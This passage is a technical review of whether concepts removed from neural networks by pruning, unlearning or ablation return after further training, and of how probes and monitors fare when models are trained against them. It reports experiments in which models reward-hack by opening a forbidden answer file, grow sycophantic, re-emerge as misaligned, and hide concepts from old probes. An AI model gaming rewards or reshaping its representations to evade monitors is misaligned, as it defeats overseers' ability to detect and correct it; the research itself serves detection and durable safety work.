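| Retrained for 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered almost completely in two epochs, but zeroing half the network had removed nearly all its ability to recognise names of any kind, not just place names. In one run, its F1 fell from 0.959 to 0.049 on place names and from 0.936 to 0.028 on all names.

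The retraining data contained thousands of labelled place names, so the model could learn the task from scratch. It had originally needed only three epochs to learn it. Lo and colleagues don't report its score after two epochs of the original fine-tuning, so their results don't show that it learned faster the second time.

In DistilGPT2, zeroing the place-name neurons did much less damage than zeroing random ones, though one would expect the opposite if those neurons were the most important for the task. One likely reason is that random pruning zeroed about half of the first layer, which every later layer depends on, while very few of the place-name neurons were in that layer. Lo and colleagues note that the model recovered more slowly after random pruning, and take this as a sign that a pruned concept returns in a more directed way. But the randomly pruned model had more to recover, and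 it gained more in the first two epochs (0.111 against 0.069). Both versions also ended above their original scores, so part of the recovery probably came from longer training.

### Where the pruned concept went

To find out which neurons had replaced the pruned ones, Lo and colleagues gave each neuron a concept saliency score. They ranked the neurons as they had for pruning, divided the ranking into groups of 100, and scored each group by its position, with 1.0 for the top group. Before pruning, 22% of DistilBERT's salient neurons (those scoring above 0.5) were in the last layer. After retraining, the last layer's share had fallen to 9% and layer 4's had risen from 14% to 20%. Lo and colleagues conclude that the concept moved to earlier layers.

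The scores are weak evidence of such a move. Because saliency is a rank, about half of the neurons score above 0.5 however little the network has learned about places. A neuron that stays at zero drops to the bottom of the ranking, so the remaining neurons fill the top half whatever they have learned. Pruning had affected the last layer most, which left most of the remaining neurons in earlier layers. Lo and colleagues say they adjusted for the number of neurons left in each layer, but the percentages add up to 100 across layers, as unadjusted shares would.

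The other two models don't clearly show the move either. For the unpruned DistilGPT2, the last layer's share of the salient neurons is 26% in one table and 7% in another. In GPT-2, the salient neurons ended up spread fairly evenly across the layers, and the last layer's share rose from 0.8% to 11.2%.

Individual neurons give better evidence that the concept moved. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded most to words such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight epochs they included both "Malaysian" and "Bronze", so the neuron was responding to both the new concept and the old one.

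Lo and colleagues tentatively suggest that neurons take over a concept more easily if they already responded to something similar. They compared the average meaning of each neuron's top five words before and after retraining. In DistilBERT, neurons with high saliency after retraining tended to keep similar top words. In DistilGPT2, most neurons kept similar top words whatever their saliency, which may only mean that they changed little. When they pruned the neurons for people's names in DistilBERT, the last two layers ended with high average saliency (0.80 and 0.87) but the lowest similarity of all the layers (0.11 and 0.04), which counts against the suggestion.

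The algorithm may also have let some of the zeroed neurons become active again during retraining. A map of the retrained model labels the pruned neurons as inactive, but the algorithm also compares their top words before and after retraining, which would be pointless if none of them reactivated. If many did, part of the concept may have returned to its old neurons instead of moving.

### Resurfacing after unlearning

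A stricter test is to retrain a model only on data that could not teach it what it lost. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Dormant to Deleted* with ResNet-18, a small image network, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They trained the network on all the photographs, then used various unlearning methods to remove the influence of 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Several of these methods lowered accuracy on those pictures to around 50%. They then fine-tuned the network on only the other photographs, and accuracy on the 500 rose to nearly 100%.

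A network that had never seen the 500 pictures received the same fine-tuning, and its accuracy on them stayed at about 50%. The other photographs therefore could not have taught the unlearned networks to recognise the forgotten ones, so what those networks had learned from the forgotten pictures must have survived in their weights. Using unusual pictures mattered because a network can classify typical aeroplanes correctly without having trained on those particular images. The result also held for 500 unusual pictures drawn from all ten classes, for a larger network and for two other datasets.

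The evidence for large language models is less direct, because training one from scratch without a few chosen facts is expensive. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used three methods to make Llama 3 8B unlearn sets of facts. They then trained the model again on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that are hard to infer from one another, such as the years of different historical events.

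The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method. For example, if the original model scored 80%, the unlearned model would score at least 70.4%. The rate somewhat overstates recovery, because guessing on a question with four options already gives 25% accuracy. In this example, a model that knew nothing would have a recovery rate of 31%. Counting only accuracy above chance, the unlearned model's recovery rate would still be about 83%.

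Deeb and Roger also made up birth years for invented people and taught them to the model by fine-tuning. A model that had never learned these facts scored at most 31.2% on the test questions after training on the other facts, which confirms that knowing some of the facts was little help in guessing the others. Two of the unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%, so their accuracy was also below 35%, close to that of the model that had never learned the facts. The third method, representation misdirection, had a high recovery rate. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model more superficially than its main training does, and they warn that tests on newly taught facts can make unlearning look more durable than it is, though they had only one such dataset.

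### Which data brings knowledge back

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that the form of a text can matter more than its topic in helping a model recover forgotten knowledge. The experiment used Llama-2-7b-chat fine-tuned on questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. The researchers made the model unlearn ten of the authors, then fine-tuned it on one of two datasets. The first contained questions asking for the full names of other authors, in the same form as the test questions. The second contained questions about the forgotten authors' birthplaces, jobs and other details.

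Training on questions about other authors' names brought back more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods tested, and completely restored them with one. With another method, training on questions about the forgotten authors themselves restored none of the names at one setting, even though those questions contained them. The researchers counted an answer only if it gave the exact full name, which a model is very unlikely to guess for an invented person.

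Their explanation is that the unlearning had partly taught the model not to answer questions of that form, and fine-tuning on similar questions reversed this. In the unlearned model, fine-tuning on the similar questions changed the weights in nearly the same direction as fine-tuning on the forgotten ones. A developer who tests durability only on text about the removed topic may therefore miss the data most likely to restore it.

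The study also re-examined an earlier benchmark that had attributed the recovery to the topic of the further training data. The benchmark's on-topic datasets were larger, so models had trained on them for more steps. When the number of steps was equal and each model was scored at its best point, the advantage of on-topic data largely disappeared. In an experiment on unlearning the Harry Potter books, training on meaningless filler text restored about as much of the unlearned knowledge as training on descriptions of the characters.

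Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, found that ordinary fine-tuning of an image generator, such as teaching it a new subject or style, can also partly restore an erased concept. They looked for attention heads whose outputs change least when the original generator is fine-tuned on unrelated concepts. After erased generators were fine-tuned, the outputs of these stable heads were closer to the original generator's than other heads' outputs were.

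### Why unrelated training can undo a removal

Siddiqui and colleagues found that the methods whose effects were easiest to undo had barely changed the network's weights. To see why this could matter, suppose a network has one weight, w, and its loss on the retained data is (w² − 4)². The loss is zero at w = 2 and w = −2, and rises to 16 between them. The original network has w = 2. If unlearning moves w to 1.8, the network may stop recognising the forgotten pictures, but its loss rises to 0.58. Further training on the retained data then moves w back to 2, and the network recognises the pictures again. If unlearning moves w to −2 instead, the loss is already zero, so further training leaves w there.

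Real networks have millions of weights, so the researchers measured the distance between the original and unlearned weights, and checked whether accuracy drops when the two sets are mixed in varying proportions, as it would in the toy example at the halfway point, w = 0. Mixing the original weights with those of the network that had never seen the forgotten pictures produced such a drop, but mixing them with those of some of the easily reversed networks did not.

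The distance the weights moved was a better predictor than the accuracy drop of how well the forgetting survived retraining. A method designed to produce such a drop while moving the weights only a short distance was less durable than methods that moved them further. Distance can't be the whole explanation, since a large change to weights unrelated to the forgotten pictures would leave the knowledge intact. The model regained somewhat less of the lost accuracy when the researchers retrained it on new photographs from the same classes instead of the retained photographs it had already seen.

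### When the developer lifts a penalty

A penalty during training can also suppress a behaviour only temporarily. Kaczér and colleagues describe a study of emergent misalignment in which Soligo and colleagues (2026) penalised the model for departing from its original output probabilities. This suppressed the general misalignment, but the misalignment appeared after very little training without the penalty.

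Kaczér and colleagues also report Soligo and colleagues' explanation of why the misalignment spreads, which is that becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned on one topic only, and gives a more stable solution. If so, the penalty keeps the model at a solution that training would otherwise move it away from, and the model moves to the general one when the penalty is removed. This could happen even if the penalised model was not already misaligned in general. If the later training still included the harmful data, the model could have learned general misalignment from that data. A useful control would be to train the original model equally briefly on the same data without the penalty. If it became misaligned just as quickly, that would suggest the earlier training with the penalty had not made the model faster to become misaligned.

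Accidental features of the training data can also make misalignment seem more or less permanent than it is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful answers and then on good ones. At first, a few good answers seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but this depended largely on differences in answer length. Once the lengths matched, fine-tuning could misalign and realign the same models over several cycles.

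### When fast relearning is evidence

A model that relearns a skill quickly may have kept the skill itself, or only other abilities that make the skill easier to learn. An experiment in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a model that controls a simulated robot arm using camera images and written instructions. To remove one of the model's ten skills, the researchers trained a separate copy of the starting model on that skill alone, calculated how its weights had changed, and subtracted a multiple of that change from the ten-skill model.

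The subtraction removed five of the ten skills while leaving at least moderate success on the others. It failed to remove three others, and subtracting either of the remaining two disabled all ten. When the simulation began from new positions, success on the five removed skills stayed at zero, but success on the other skills averaged only 52% of its normal level.

The researchers then retrained one edited model to open a drawer, the skill it was missing. They compared it with the starting model, which had never learned this skill, and with the unedited ten-skill model. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

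| Training steps | Starting model | Edited model | Unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 250 | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| 500 | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 95% | 95% |

After 250 steps, the edited model was clearly ahead, which Wang and colleagues see as a sign that the subtraction had masked the skill. By 500 steps, the starting model had caught up, so a researcher who checked only then would have missed the early lead.

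The comparison covers only one skill and one training run, but a bigger weakness is that the edited model had also learned nine other tasks in the same simulated world, which the starting model apparently had not. The edited model may have relearned to open the drawer quickly because it could already move the arm and handle objects. A model trained only on the other nine tasks would be a better control. Wang and colleagues had trained one for another part of the study, where it never opened the drawer and succeeded on the other tasks 95.6% of the time, but they didn't include it in the relearning test.

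*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) tested networks that classify handwritten digits. After only the last layer was refitted on all ten digits, a network that had never seen one of the digits recognised it 95.3% of the time. Networks that had seen the digit and then unlearned it scored between 96.8% and 98.5%. The lower layers of the network that had never seen the digit were already good enough for the refitted last layer to recognise it, so a high score after refitting doesn't show that a network had kept anything specific to that digit.

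In language models, some of the apparent recovery may not be recovered knowledge. A forum post, *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, examined models' answers on WMDP, the multiple-choice test used earlier to measure unlearning. Only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers seemed genuine, and the others came with contradictory reasoning or degenerate text. After one unlearning method, further fine-tuning also raised the MMLU score, so the model may have been regaining general ability.

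The experiment with the aeroplane pictures avoids most of these problems, because the retraining data contained none of the forgotten pictures and the control network had trained on everything except those pictures. To test whether a behaviour survived silencing, a developer needs the same kind of comparison. But a matching control is hard to build for a behaviour such as flattery, because a model may learn it from many documents.

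### Removals that have lasted

Some removals have held up well against the further training that researchers tried. Siddiqui and colleagues had the most success with methods that moved the weights far from their original values. One method added random noise to every weight and then trained on the retained pictures to repair the damage. Another directly rewarded distance from the original weights. Both kept accuracy on the forgotten pictures much lower after further training than earlier methods did, but the most durable methods also produced the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

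*Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in its unlearning method, which adds a penalty to make the removal more durable. With the penalty's weight at 0.0001, the unlearned model was highly vulnerable to attacks that restored the knowledge. A weight of 0.001 made it less vulnerable without reducing the knowledge that was meant to stay. At 0.01, the model started to lose some of that knowledge about facts outside the training set, and at 1.0 it also lost facts that the training was supposed to preserve.

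Greater durability doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* paraphrased the forgotten questions into many forms before unlearning, so that the model could not just learn to avoid one form. Less of the forgotten material then came back, the unlearning took fewer steps, and the model kept more of its other abilities. For image generators, Li and colleagues erased concepts without changing the stable attention heads. They reasoned that later fine-tuning tends to preserve and reuse these heads, so an erasure stored there is easier to undo. In their tests, the erased concepts were less likely to return and the quality of other images stayed high.

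Keeping knowledge out of most of the weights from the start can also delay its return. Selective gradient masking slowed the relearning of biology about as much as filtering the data did.

All of these results depend on the kind of further training that the researchers tried. Siddiqui and colleagues tested a method designed to make unlearning in language models resistant to fine-tuning, and found that it added no protection in their image network. Deeb and Roger tested another such method on a language model. After searching a wider range of training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

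### After training with an ablated direction

A literature search found no study that fine-tuned a model with a direction ablated and then trained it further to see whether the behaviour came back. Pruning, unlearning and subtracting weights are different operations, so their results are only indirect evidence.

Fel and colleagues' analysis of simple networks suggests that a concept the model already used can return as soon as the developer removes the projection. If the projection stays, further training can still rebuild the concept elsewhere in the model when the new data rewards it.

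The closest experiment is *Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025), which repeatedly ablated and retrained DistilGPT2. In each cycle, Kapelko used sparse autoencoders to find the features most strongly associated with 1,000 false statements written by GPT-4, ablated up to 50 of those features, and then fine-tuned the model on the same statements for five epochs. The paper's deception score fell sharply after each ablation and recovered during fine-tuning, with no lasting decline over ten cycles. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from about 41.5 to 56.5.

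Kapelko's experiment doesn't establish his conclusion that deception is spread through the network and can't simply be cut out, because the fine-tuning data consisted entirely of the behaviour he had tried to remove. The score also measures how strongly internal features respond to false statements, not how often the model produces them. Most of the rise in perplexity came during fine-tuning, so repeated training on false statements might have caused it even without ablation. Kapelko acknowledges that he ran no control with random features.

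The experiment shows how quickly a fixed block can go out of date. Kapelko first tried to ablate the same features in every cycle, but perplexity rose as high as 120 after the first round of fine-tuning. He concluded that the training had changed the model's activations so much that the original features no longer described them. When he chose new features in each cycle, the behaviour sometimes shifted back onto features he had already ablated, so he had to exclude those from the score.

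## How to tell a removed concept from a hidden one

In Samanta and colleagues' autoencoders, restoring a single bias raised the suppressed feature's AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815. The network computes a score for the feature, adds the bias, and passes the sum through a ReLU unit. Suppose the scores are 0.5 and 0.4 on two inputs that contain the feature, and 0.1 and −0.2 on two that don't. With a bias of −0.6, all four outputs are zero, so they can't be used to rank the inputs. With a bias of −0.2, the outputs are 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0, so both inputs with the feature rank above both without it. Changing the bias only moves the cut-off, so the higher AUROC means the network was already computing a useful score before the bias was restored.

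The same repair didn't help when the encoder had been trained too, because the encoder had almost stopped producing the feature. But a failed restoration doesn't always mean the feature is gone. In another version, Samanta and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and put a trainable layer between it and the output. Restoring the bias then gave an AUROC of only 0.538, but restoring the output's weights as well gave 0.688, so the network still held information that the first repair hadn't recovered.

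### Inputs that lack the feature

Samanta and colleagues also tried a different repair, replacing the ReLU unit with the absolute value of the score. On inputs that contained the feature, this seemed to work as well as restoring the bias, but it failed badly on inputs without the feature.

| Repair | Error when the feature is present | Error when it is absent | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.397 | 0.000 | 0.505 |
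| Restore the bias | 0.223 | 0.001 | 0.815 |
| Take the absolute value | 0.229 | 0.912 | 0.159 |

Inputs containing the opposite feature produced the most negative scores, which have the largest absolute values. The repaired output therefore responded more strongly to the wrong feature than to the right one, and it averaged 0.766 even on an empty input. A developer who tested only inputs with the right feature would have concluded that both repairs had recovered the feature. A developer could make the same mistake with a language model, because a detector that flags every text also flags every harmful one.

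### What a failed probe can mean

A linear probe can get worse even when the network encodes the concept exactly as before. Samanta and colleagues left the suppressed feature out of the later training inputs, so the encoder weights for that feature stayed the same. A linear probe's AUROC for the feature still fell from 0.867 to 0.702, probably because training had changed how the encoder represented the other features, which then interfered more with it. Boosted decision trees, a more flexible classifier, still scored 0.927, close to the 0.931 they scored before suppression.

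Training the encoder at full speed left the linear probe close to chance, but the trees still scored 0.722. The remaining signal was faint enough that adding random noise a tenth as large as the original activations lowered the trees' score to near chance too, at 0.502. The researchers describe this as a stress test, not a model of the noise in a real network, so a later layer might still have been able to use the signal.

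### Five levels of monitoring

Fel and colleagues organise these tests into five levels. Each level allows the developer to change more of the original probe.

| Level | Test | What failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reuse the old linear probe | The encoding has changed, but the concept may still be easy to find |
| 2 | Train a new linear probe at the same layer | No direction at this layer separates the concept well, but a nonlinear code may remain |
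| 3 | Train a new nonlinear probe at the same layer | The layer has lost the concept, or the probe was too weak to find it |
| 4 | Train a probe at another layer | The concept is missing there too, or is spread over several layers or tokens |
| 5 | Have a separate model examine the input or output | The text shows no sign of the concept that this model can detect |

A probe's failure is most informative when the developer also knows the result at the next level. If the old probe fails and a new linear one succeeds, the concept has moved. If both linear probes fail and a nonlinear one succeeds, the concept is still encoded nonlinearly, as the bird backgrounds were after LEACE. With an eraser, the developer has to probe the activations after the edit, because the concept is often still readable just before the edit.

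At level 4, the developer's choice of layer matters. Finding the concept below the block shows only that the model computed it. If the developer also finds it above the block, it got past the block. Level 5 gives no information about the model's activations, but it can show that the behaviour has continued.

None of the levels shows whether the model uses the concept. A model that refuses harmful requests must recognise them, so a probe for harmfulness should succeed on it. Fel and colleagues therefore measured behaviour separately from the probes in three experiments on language models.

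### Sycophancy

The first experiment used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two replies to the same prompt. OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, becomes more sycophantic during DPO. To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, told it that its answer was wrong, and counted how often it changed it.

Removing sycophantic examples from the data hardly helped. A language model acting as judge found sycophancy in under 1% of the examples, and more often in the rejected replies than in the preferred ones. OLMo's sycophancy probably comes from a difference between the two models that wrote the replies. A large model wrote the preferred replies and a small model wrote the rejected ones, and the large model is more than ten times as sycophantic. OLMo may learn this difference from many replies that look harmless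 individually.

Fel and colleagues added a gradient × input penalty to make the model's preference between replies rely less on a sycophancy direction at layer 17. Sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO, and the model kept almost all the gains on six benchmarks. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Preventative steering gave moderate results. Filtering the data, penalising individual replies and changing the prompts did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces both sycophancy and useful learning. Two other reliance penalties also failed, so the result depends on the penalty's formula.

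The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, meaning it misranked about 7% of pairs instead of about 2%, while a newly trained linear probe stayed at 1.0. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the test replies came from ten fixed templates, five that gave in and five that stood firm. The new probe had trained on the same templates with different questions, so it only had to tell apologetic wording from confident wording. The score also came from a single training run.

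To find out where the penalty had acted, the researchers copied layers from the penalised model into the ordinary DPO model. Copying five neighbouring layers ending at or just after layer 17 reproduced about three quarters of the reduction in sycophancy, with almost no change in benchmark scores. Copying single layers from after the point where the penalty was applied reproduced none of it. The penalty had therefore mainly changed what the earlier layers output, as a penalty on gradient × input can, rather than how the later layers used it.

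### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in an unintended way. Fel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B on a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range containing the target. The exact target was in a file that the model was told not to open. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and the share that solved the puzzle without opening the file fell to zero.

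This time the researchers penalised expressing the concept rather than relying on it. They took a direction for forbidden actions and scored each attempt by its highest projection onto that direction. They then standardised the scores within groups of 32 attempts and subtracted up to 0.4 times the standardised score from the reward. At the full 0.4, an attempt with a reward of 1 and a score two standard deviations above average would have its reward cut to 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2.

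Every version of this penalty that used a real concept direction nearly eliminated the forbidden behaviour, and the model solved 96% to 98% of puzzles without opening the file. A random direction did not have this effect, and removing the offending attempts from the training data worked in only one of three runs. But the target was always the lowest number in the range, and a model could learn this pattern instead of opening the file, so the high "honest" solve rate doesn't show that the model worked out the target as a person would.

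The effect carried over to chess puzzles the model had not trained on. The original model opened a forbidden solution file in 30% of these puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary training on the number task, it opened the file in 99% of them. After training with the penalty, it opened the file in at most 0.4% and solved 48% to 71% honestly.

If training treats the score as a fixed number, it can lower the penalty only by changing which actions the model takes. If gradients also pass through the score, training can change how the model represents the same action. With gradients through the score, the old probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on permitted and forbidden actions) fell from 0.98 to 0.57. Without them, it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A newly trained linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

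Balanced accuracy depends on the probe's cut-off, so part of the fall to 0.57 could come from a general shift in scores that left the ranking intact. All the models also read the same attempts, written by the original model. This makes the comparison fair, but it tests only whether a trained model recognises a forbidden action in another model's transcript. The test can't use a model's own attempts if it never opens the file, because those attempts contain no forbidden actions.

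### Harmlessness

The third experiment built on *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which fine-tuned two models to make their activations look harmless to a probe. The models were Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed and Mistral 7B, which had never had safety training of this kind. With a fixed probe, the training penalty fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. When the researchers updated the probe after every step, harmful answers became much less common. New linear probes could still detect harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, about the same as in the original models.

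But the models explicitly refused in at most 1% of their replies to harmful prompts. In one example, the model took a request about a bomb as a cooking question and gave a chicken recipe. Many other replies were broken text, especially from Mistral. A harm score counts such replies as successes, so someone also has to read the output. In a separate experiment on honesty, the trained model's replies stayed coherent, and its score on a test of lying under pressure rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75.

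Fel and colleagues repeated the harmlessness experiment but replaced the activation penalty with a reward. A frozen copy of the original model processed each answer, and the projection of its activations onto a difference-of-means vector for harmfulness determined the reward. The harm score in the table runs from 0 to 1.

| Model and training | Harm score | Safe prompts refused | Other safe prompts refused | AUROC of old probe |
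|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 0.70 | 2% | 9% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, updated probe | 0.16 | 2% | 9% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, frozen copy | 0.01 | 20% | 33% | 0.84 |
| Llama, original | 0.71 | 2% | 11% | 0.87 |
| Llama, updated probe | 0.19 | 10% | 14% | 0.52 |
| Llama, frozen copy | 0.01 | 14% | 19% | 0.85 |

The frozen copy reduced harm the most and preserved the old probe, but it also refused 14% to 20% of safe prompts. These figures understate the problem, because the researchers picked the version of each model with the lowest harm score among those that refused at most 20% of these prompts. Mistral's figure is exactly at that limit, and it refused a third of the safe prompts that played no part in this choice. The researchers also trained each setting only once.

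When the frozen copy supplied the reward, the harmfulness direction in Mistral turned by about 50 degrees, yet the old probe still worked. A change in direction alone therefore does not show that a monitor has failed. When gradients passed through the probe instead, the old probe's AUROC on Mistral eventually dropped to 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. New linear probes still reached at least 0.83, and nonlinear probes added only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in a model trained without the harm penalty. The concept had changed direction but did not appear to be encoded nonlinearly.

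Longer training with the frozen copy exposed a different problem. The answers to harmful prompts turned into long moralising passages or strings of refusals, and Mistral answered only 40% of safe prompts and Llama 58%. Neither the harm score, which stayed at 0.01, nor the old probe, which stayed accurate (0.85 on Mistral and 0.86 on Llama), revealed this problem.

### Penalising reliance or erasing the concept

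Penalising a model's reliance on a concept can change its decisions as effectively as erasing the concept. Fel and colleagues compared the two approaches on chest X-rays, using a classifier meant to detect a collapsed lung. In the training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain and no other patient did. An ordinary linear classifier on a frozen image model got 33.3% of cases right in the worst of the four patient groups, compared with 56.0% for one trained on balanced data. Given a direction for the drain, both penalties and erasers closed most of that gap. The two approaches should give similar results here, because a linear classifier that puts no weight on a direction gives the same score whether or not that direction is present. The test set had only 25 patients per group, so small differences between methods mean little.

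Reliance penalties and erasers leave different information for monitors. When the image model is frozen, the old probe still works after a reliance penalty, but an eraser removes the linear signal that the probe needs. The difference is less clear when a penalty such as gradient × input can change the lower layers.

Reliance is also easier to check, because a developer can change only the gender on a CV and see whether the score changes. No similar test can prove that gender is absent from the activations. But a model that still represents gender has less to relearn if later training data rewards using it. For a CV screener, which needs to be fair and open to inspection, penalising reliance seems the better choice. For dangerous knowledge, the developer wants the information gone, so it isn't enough that the model doesn't use it for now.

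### A probe that stayed accurate

Training against a probe doesn't always damage it. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used DPO to make Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, less toxic. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They used a probe to pick the least toxic reply as the preferred one and the most toxic as the rejected one. For comparison, they also picked replies with a separate text classifier instead of the probe.

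| Replies chosen by | Toxic replies (23% before training) | AUROC of the probe used in training | AUROC of newly trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | none used | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.992 |

Toxicity stayed easier to detect after training with the probe than after training with the classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to prefer the replies a probe favours encourages it to keep the features the probe reads. The experiments of Fel and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the probe survived because it only labelled the data before training began, so no gradient passed through it. But no gradient passed through a probe during training with the classifier either, so this does not explain why newly trained probes did so much worse afterwards.

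Wehner and Fritz also tried ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments, with a penalty whose gradients passed through the probe. The probe used in training then had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 after fine-tuning without the penalty. New probes reached 0.973. The pattern matches the reward-hacking results, but the damage was far smaller. The penalty lowered the share of toxic replies only from 38% to 35%.

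These results are noisy. They come from one run of a model with a billion parameters, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the gap between 11% and 14% is three replies. After training with a single probe, new probes scored below the old one, which is odd because a well-trained new probe should at least match it. Each probe had only 500 training examples, and a less toxic model produces few toxic replies to learn from. The study shows that a probe can still work after being used for training, but not how often this happens.

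### A test protocol

The following tests would catch most of the failures described so far.

1. **Prepare the controls.** Train one model on the same data without the intervention, and another with a random direction in place of the concept's. The first is essential because the data alone can change a model's safety, as the hallucination data did to refusal in the work of Tang and colleagues. Save the old probe, and set aside some test prompts that will play no part in choosing the final model.

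2. **Measure the target behaviour.** Use inputs with and without the concept, in more than one context, and with any temporary edit switched off if the deployed model won't have it. Where possible, change only the concept in an input and see whether the output changes. Read a sample of the replies too. Tang and colleagues checked some of their automatic labels by hand to separate harmful answers from incoherent ones.

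3. **Run several safety benchmarks.** Include at least one that measures refusal of safe requests. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), which tested whether controlling sycophancy during training also changes refusal, made harmful requests both directly and with pressure from the user. The two can give different results, because a model may refuse a plain request and give in when the user insists.

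4. **Check that the model can still learn.** Compare it with the unedited control on held-out examples of what the training data was meant to teach, as well as on general tests. Repeat this for each kind of training the developer plans to use, since a vector that is harmless in supervised fine-tuning can ruin reinforcement learning.

5. **Probe the activations.** Test the old probe, a new linear one and a new nonlinear one at the edited layer, then new probes at later layers. Give every model the same texts, and train the new probes on different wording from the wording used to test them. Run the same probes on the controls, because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a probe.

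6. **Train the model further.** Use data that doesn't contain the behaviour, and give the same training to a model that never learned it, as in the experiment with the aeroplane pictures. Repeat all the measurements at several points during this training, because a model can pass every test after 50 updates and fail after 400.
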